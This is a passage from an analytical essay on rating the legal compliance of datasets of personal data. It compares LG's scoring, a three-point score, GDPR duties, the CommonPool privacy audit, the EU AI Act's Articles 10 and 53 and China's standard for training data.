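A published rating can become outdated when the law, the facts or the rubric changes. In LG's framework, a lawsuit for more than 10 billion won (several million US dollars) over a dataset lowers the dataset's score by 0.40. An earlier version of the Compliance Rating Scheme (Bohacek and Vilanova, 2024) had no criterion for reproducible collection, the only criterion MS COCO now meets. MS COCO's F rating is therefore meaningful only if the scheme's version is given with it.

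A rating also needs to specify a jurisdiction, since I-MED's scans may be personal data in the EU though not in Australia. LG AI Research describes its standards as "neither absolute nor final" and recommends adapting them to each country's law, but each dataset in the public database gets one overall class. One criterion also reflects LG's own markets, giving a geographically restricted dataset a higher score if it can be used in South Korea, the United States or the EU.

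The intended use can matter even more, because LG's most heavily weighted criterion, the risk of disputes over outputs, depends on the model as well as the data. A dataset with full marks on every other criterion scores 5.00 if a company uses it to train a classifier, which produces no pictures or text. If the company instead trains a generator that is likely to imitate the originals, the same dataset scores 4.40, and a cap limits its rating to B-1.

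A usable rating would read something like "lawful for testing face detectors for bias, under the GDPR, as of 5 December 2026". It should also name the controller whose legal basis the rater checked, because a buyer may not be able to rely on the same basis.

### The case for simple sums

Despite these limits, simple sums are easy to check. Anyone can recalculate a three-point score in seconds and dispute a particular answer, provided the raters publish all three answers. A user who disagrees with one of LG's public ratings has to guess how the company handled the missing criteria. *VIDS* also adds up marks, and it bases them only on public files, so others can repeat the scoring.

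Adding up scores also costs little. A legal opinion on each of the 60 datasets in the 2024 audit would have cost far more than reading their web pages, and the answers would have depended on who planned to use the data. Even without legal opinions, the audit could show that few makers published evidence of basic safeguards. ICMR moved from expert judgements to numbers partly to compare datasets from different centres.

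There is also a case for equal weights. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes such as students' grades nearly as well as using fitted weights. A designer with no data on legal outcomes has little basis for giving consent a weight of 3% rather than 10%, and equal weights at least avoid a false impression of precision. But Dawes's result concerns how accurate predictions are on average, while a company buying a dataset needs to know whether it can lawfully use that particular dataset.

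A sum also rewards gradual improvement. If the makers of a scraped face dataset add a working removal process, the dataset's score rises, even if it still lacks a legal basis. Under a strict gate, the dataset would fail either way, so its makers would have less reason to add the process.

A rubric can use both methods. *SetGo* (2026) describes software that checks scientific datasets against a chosen policy. Its strictest built-in policy requires a score of at least 0.7 for how easily others can find and reuse the data, a complete record of the data's origin, and a published licence, so a high score cannot make up for a missing licence. Each rule gives a separate verdict of compliant, partial or non-compliant, with an explanation, so the dataset's makers can see which requirement they failed.

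A rating for personal data could likewise publish the sum of safeguards beside a separate verdict on the legal basis. A buyer with 60 candidate datasets could use the sum to choose five, then pay a lawyer to check them for the intended use. The buyer should keep anonymised datasets out of the first step, because ranking by the sum would put the railway's passenger counts last.

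## Legal duties that the three criteria do not measure

Suppose a university in Dublin pays 2,000 volunteers to read aloud for a speech dataset. An ethics board approves the project, every volunteer signs a clear consent form, and a web page lets them have their recordings corrected or deleted. The dataset scores 3 out of 3 for compliance. But the GDPR requires more than a valid legal basis and an erasure process, and the university could still breach it in at least eight ways:

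| Duty | GDPR provision | How the university could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Article 5(1)(b) | It lets an insurer search the recordings for signs of illness, though volunteers agreed only to research on speech recognition |
| Data minimisation | Article 5(1)(c) | It publishes exact dates of birth when users need only age groups |
| Storage limitation | Article 5(1)(e) | It keeps the volunteers' bank details for years after paying them |
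| Security | Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 | It leaves the list that links names to recordings on an unprotected server |
| Notice about data from elsewhere | Article 14 | It adds recordings from a partner laboratory without telling the speakers |
| Transfers abroad | Articles 44 to 49 | It sends the recordings to a company outside the EU without the required safeguards |
| Children's data | Articles 8 and 12(1) | It includes 12-year-olds with their parents' consent but explains the project to them only in legal language |
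| Proof of compliance | Articles 5(2) and 30 | The project leader retires and nobody can find the signed forms or a record of who received the data |

Article 5 relaxes some of these duties for scientific research. It treats research as compatible with the original purpose and lets researchers keep data for longer, provided they apply the safeguards in Article 89. A linguist could therefore probably reuse the recordings to study accents, but the insurer could not rely on the same rule to set its prices.

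Data minimisation also depends on the dataset's purpose. A study of accents may need each speaker's home town, while a general speech recogniser probably doesn't. A rater who sees only a list of the dataset's fields cannot tell whether the dataset contains more personal data than its purpose requires.

Security matters even when anyone can download the recordings, because the volunteers never agreed to have their names published. If someone steals the list of names, Article 33 normally requires the university to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Article 34 also requires it to tell the volunteers if the theft puts them at high risk.

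The rules on transfers of data abroad are the hardest to apply to a public dataset. A controller can send data to a country whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, or sign standard contract clauses with the recipient. In some cases it can rely on explicit consent, which FHIBE's form requests. A university that offers a dataset as an open download has no contract with its users. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Swedish church volunteer had not transferred data abroad merely by posting her colleagues' details on a web page that people in other countries could read. The ruling predates the GDPR, and it is unclear whether it would protect a university that publishes a dataset so that laboratories worldwide can copy it.

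### What auditors found in CommonPool

CommonPool, a web dataset of 12.8 billion links to captioned images, would not get full marks for compliance, but it is a useful case because auditors have examined its contents as well as its documentation. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, computer scientists and legal scholars downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, about 12.8 million entries, in April 2025.

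The auditors used software to read text inside the images, then ran Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that detects personal information, on that text and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, but many of these were false alarms. It also flagged random digits as account numbers. The auditors therefore used the results only to decide where to look, and counted an example only after confirming it by hand.

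Their search for job applications shows how much this checking reduced the numbers:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| The text mentions a résumé, CV or cover letter | 3,770 |
| The auditors could download the image | 3,634 |
| It shows a legible document that is not an obvious sample | 805 |
| At least three details match a person's online profile or news coverage | 168 |

Scaling the 168 images up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of about 168,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because many real applicants have no public profile to match. Some of the résumés listed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Others revealed details about people besides the applicant, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth.

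The auditors also found passports, driving licences, US social security numbers, and credit cards with their security codes. One social security number was in a military document that an account with the person's name had posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the copy.

In 142 entries, a full name appeared with the person's race, religion or sexual orientation. One was a news photograph of a couple, with a caption that named a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the picture to a reporter for an article, which is not consent to AI training. Another entry showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

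CommonPool's download tool blurs faces by default, so the auditors tested how many it misses. They ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images, and it detected faces in 1,445 images in which CommonPool's software had detected none. They checked these by hand and confirmed real human faces in 854, which suggests that 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset show faces the tool fails to blur. Most of the missed faces were tiny and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child who was clearly under 13.

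The download tool also extracts hidden data that cameras store in picture files. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The auditors re-examined 5,000 of them and found that 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also contained a full name. Developers rarely need a person's location to train an image model.

### Which duties the findings engage

The auditors connect these findings to several parts of the GDPR:

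| Finding | Duty |
|---|---|
| Well over 100,000 résumés in a general image dataset | Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) |
| Pictures that people shared for a news story or a job search | Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
| Credit cards and identity documents | Security, Article 32 |
| Millions of faces that the blurring tool missed | Data protection by design, Article 25 |
| People whose contact details the scraper does not have | Notice, Article 14 |
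| Sensitive data on a very large scale | Impact assessment, Article 35 |

The argument about minimisation is especially strong, because a model can learn what ordinary pictures look like without 136,000 people's résumés. CommonPool's makers had reason to remove the résumés, since they acknowledged in the datasheet that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data.

Storage is also a problem, because CommonPool keeps captions and web addresses even when the links no longer work. In the sample, 21.4% of the links were broken, and in about a fifth of these cases the website refused access. A person's name can therefore stay in a CommonPool caption long after they have removed the picture from the web.

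The auditors' legal analysis goes too far in places. They call every face image biometric data, but an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data only through processing such as face recognition. They also list children's data among the special categories in Article 9, but contradict this elsewhere. They argue that a company whose copy was stolen could not notify the people affected because it would not know how to reach them, but Article 34 allows a public announcement when individual notice would take disproportionate effort. These problems do not change the main conclusion, because names, passports and medical details are personal data under any interpretation.

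It is less certain whether the GDPR binds CommonPool's makers. The auditors suggest that it might if scraping counts as monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. The GDPR clearly binds a European company that downloads the dataset to train a model.

The privacy laws of California and Oregon exclude information that people have lawfully made public. The auditors argue that a scraper cannot rely on this exclusion for a whole web dataset, because each law requires a reasonable basis for believing that the person made the information public. Software that collects billions of links does not distinguish a public blog from a leaked file. Their argument is persuasive for CommonPool as a whole, although a company could make a case for particular sources, such as news sites. Oregon also requires opt-in consent for sensitive data, which includes any personal data of a child under 13.

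A rubric based on documents would miss almost everything in this audit. Its makers could add a content test. A rater would check a random sample and publish how many items contain identity documents, health details or named children. This test would also distinguish CommonPool from a web dataset of landscapes with the same compliance score.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act adds duties about data quality for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The provider must also examine the data for biases and gaps, and know where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection.

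Article 10 does not require consent, ethics approval or erasure, though the GDPR still applies. Article 10 also binds the provider of the AI system rather than the maker of the dataset. Casual Conversations, the only dataset with full marks in the 2024 audit, shows people from five US cities. A company that tested a hiring tool for Polish applicants only on those videos could breach Article 10, even if every actor had properly consented.

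The 2026 amendment, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the start of the Act's rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for AI components of certain large EU databases.

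The amendment also affects the conflict between fairness and privacy that Mittal and colleagues describe. Under strict conditions, the original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use special category data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for certain bias-detection work. A dataset could therefore lose privacy points for labels that the law allows a developer to use.

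Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out. They group its provisions under 11 headings and give each check a source, such as a GDPR article or an international standard. For privacy and data governance, the heading that covers Article 10, they list nine checks:

| Area | What the assessor checks |
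|---|---|
| Minimisation | The provider collects only necessary data and uses them only in defined contexts |
| Pseudonymisation | The provider has a way to replace identifying details |
| Security | Access depends on a person's role, and the provider encrypts the data |
| Origin | Logs record how the data changed, and each dataset version is traceable |
| Consent | The provider logs each consent and its purpose, and people can withdraw one consent without affecting others |

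A separate check covers how long the provider keeps records and when it deletes them. The mapping therefore includes purpose, storage and security, which the three-point score leaves out. Its consent checks also require more than a sentence on a web page, since the assessor has to inspect a log.

The nine checks only partly match Article 10. None of them measures errors in the data, although the Act mentions errors. The checks on consent come from Article 7 of the GDPR and are relevant only if the provider relies on consent. An assessor who applied them regardless would fail a company that had a sound case for relying on legitimate interests instead.

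Buscemi and colleagues classify eight of the nine as controls, which examine procedures and records, and only encryption as a test of what actually happens. They illustrate the mapping with software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles from the Swedish manufacturer Scania. This is probably a weak trial of the consent checks, because the software analyses network traffic rather than pictures or medical records.

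### Public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose AI models* to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Developers can adapt these models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to many tasks. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

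The AI Office published a six-page template for the summary in July 2025. It covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and the removal of illegal content. Its main purpose is to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns this template into a rubric. It breaks the template's fields into 242 metrics, so that a provider's name and its contact details, for example, count separately. An assessor scores each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then weights the score by importance. The metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness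 score.

In January 2026, the team searched for summaries by the best-known developers and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. That was before enforcement began, so the situation may have changed. They assessed four summaries from smaller organisations and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
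| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% | A and A+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% | B+ and C+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% | B+ and A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% | B+ and B+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% | D and F |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as an Article 53 summary, so the low grades may be unfair. But some of the document's answers are evasive. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The document had no section on user data.

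Blankvoort and colleagues say their overall scores are averages of the section scores, but averaging their section scores gives Bielik 83.5% for usefulness and SmolLM3 69.8%, which reverses the published order. They may have given more weight to sections with more heavily weighted metrics. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result with them, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that independent raters would agree.

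A high grade is also little evidence that the training was lawful. Bria AI reports that it used only licensed data, so the template requires few details from it. It scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. A developer that scraped millions of faces could also get an A by describing the scraping clearly. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the template's part on user data could also cover the purpose and legal basis, which would make the summaries more useful to data subjects.

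California has a similar disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law does not require developers to state whether anyone consented.

Early disclosures were vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI mentioned steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets" without giving details that people could act on. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. A rater could truthfully record that both companies had disclosed something, but Lapine could not use either disclosure to find out whether a model had been trained on her photographs.

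### China's standards for training data

China has gone further towards a checklist with pass marks. In April 2025, its market regulator, SAMR, issued a national standard for generative AI training data, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and other developers helped to draft it. It took effect on 1 November 2025 as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies as a law does.

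Under the standard, a developer needs a person's consent, or another ground in Chinese law, to collect their personal information. Sensitive personal information requires separate consent or another such ground. The developer must record the web address of every website it uses and keep a contract, licence or similar document for data from other organisations. It must not scrape data if someone has explicitly forbidden it. It must delete a person's information on request within a set time and log the deletion.

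Several requirements have numerical thresholds:

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful content in a source | At most 5% |
| Sources for each type of data | At least two, each supplying at least 1% |
| Manual check of the final data | At least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be free of the listed risks |
| Automated check of the final data | At least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be free of the listed risks |

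The numbers concern content, not consent. The standard uses a companion standard's list of risks, which range from inciting subversion of state power to infringing someone's privacy. Data can pass the manual check with 160 risky items in a sample of 4,000. At that rate, a dataset of a billion items would contain 40 million risky ones.

The rules on personal information set no percentage threshold, and an assessor must fail the developer's data collection if any one of the required results is missing. Consent is therefore a pass-or-fail condition, unlike in the three-point score. Under the requirement, the developer may rely on another legal ground, such as the rule in Chinese law that allows reasonable use of information people have made public, but the assessor looks only for records of authorisation from the people concerned. A developer could therefore meet the requirement and fail the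 assessment.

The companion standard, which took effect on the same day, sets basic requirements for generative AI services and supports their registration with the authorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its introduction to the translated text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), that the final version adds procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

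The Chinese data standard also requires separate checks for intellectual property, because copyright is a different requirement from consent. A dataset maker may need the photographer's permission even if the person in the picture has signed a valid consent form. The photographer and the person pictured are normally the same only in a selfie. An open licence on the dataset may not grant that permission. CommonPool's CC-BY licence, for example, covers its table of links and captions but not the pictures.

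### What rubrics gain and lose by following the law

The rubrics based on legal texts differ from the three-point score in what they ask and how they reach a result:

| | Three-point score | Article 53 rubric | AI Act mapping | Chinese data standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | One point | Not in the template | Log of consents and purposes | Authorisation records |
| Ethics approval | One point | Not in the template | Ethics committee or officer for the AI system | None |
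| Erasure | One point for erasure or correction | Not in the template | Withdrawal of consent and a deletion policy | Deletion on request |
| Evidence | Published documents | The published summary | Mostly internal records | Internal records and data samples |
| Result | 0 to 3 | Percentages and grades | No score | Pass or fail |

The main advantage of rubrics that start from the law is that a developer can trace each criterion to a provision and dispute the rater's reading of it. A developer cannot do this for the institutional approval criterion, since the GDPR contains no such requirement. Rubrics that start from the law are also more likely to cover less obvious duties, such as keeping records of sources or deleting data on time.

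However, they measure only what a particular law requires of particular companies. The Article 53 rubric cannot rate FairFace, because FairFace is a dataset rather than a general-purpose model. Designers who follow a legal text must still use judgement, as Blankvoort and colleagues did when they chose the weights. None of the three measures whether an ethics board reviewed the original data collection.

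The three-point score applies to any dataset about people. It would cover more of the law if its raters also asked four questions that the makers could answer publicly: what purpose people agreed to, when the makers will delete identifying records, which countries receive the data, and what a random sample of the contents revealed. The Dublin university could answer all four on a single page, and its answer about purpose would show that the insurer's use was not allowed.
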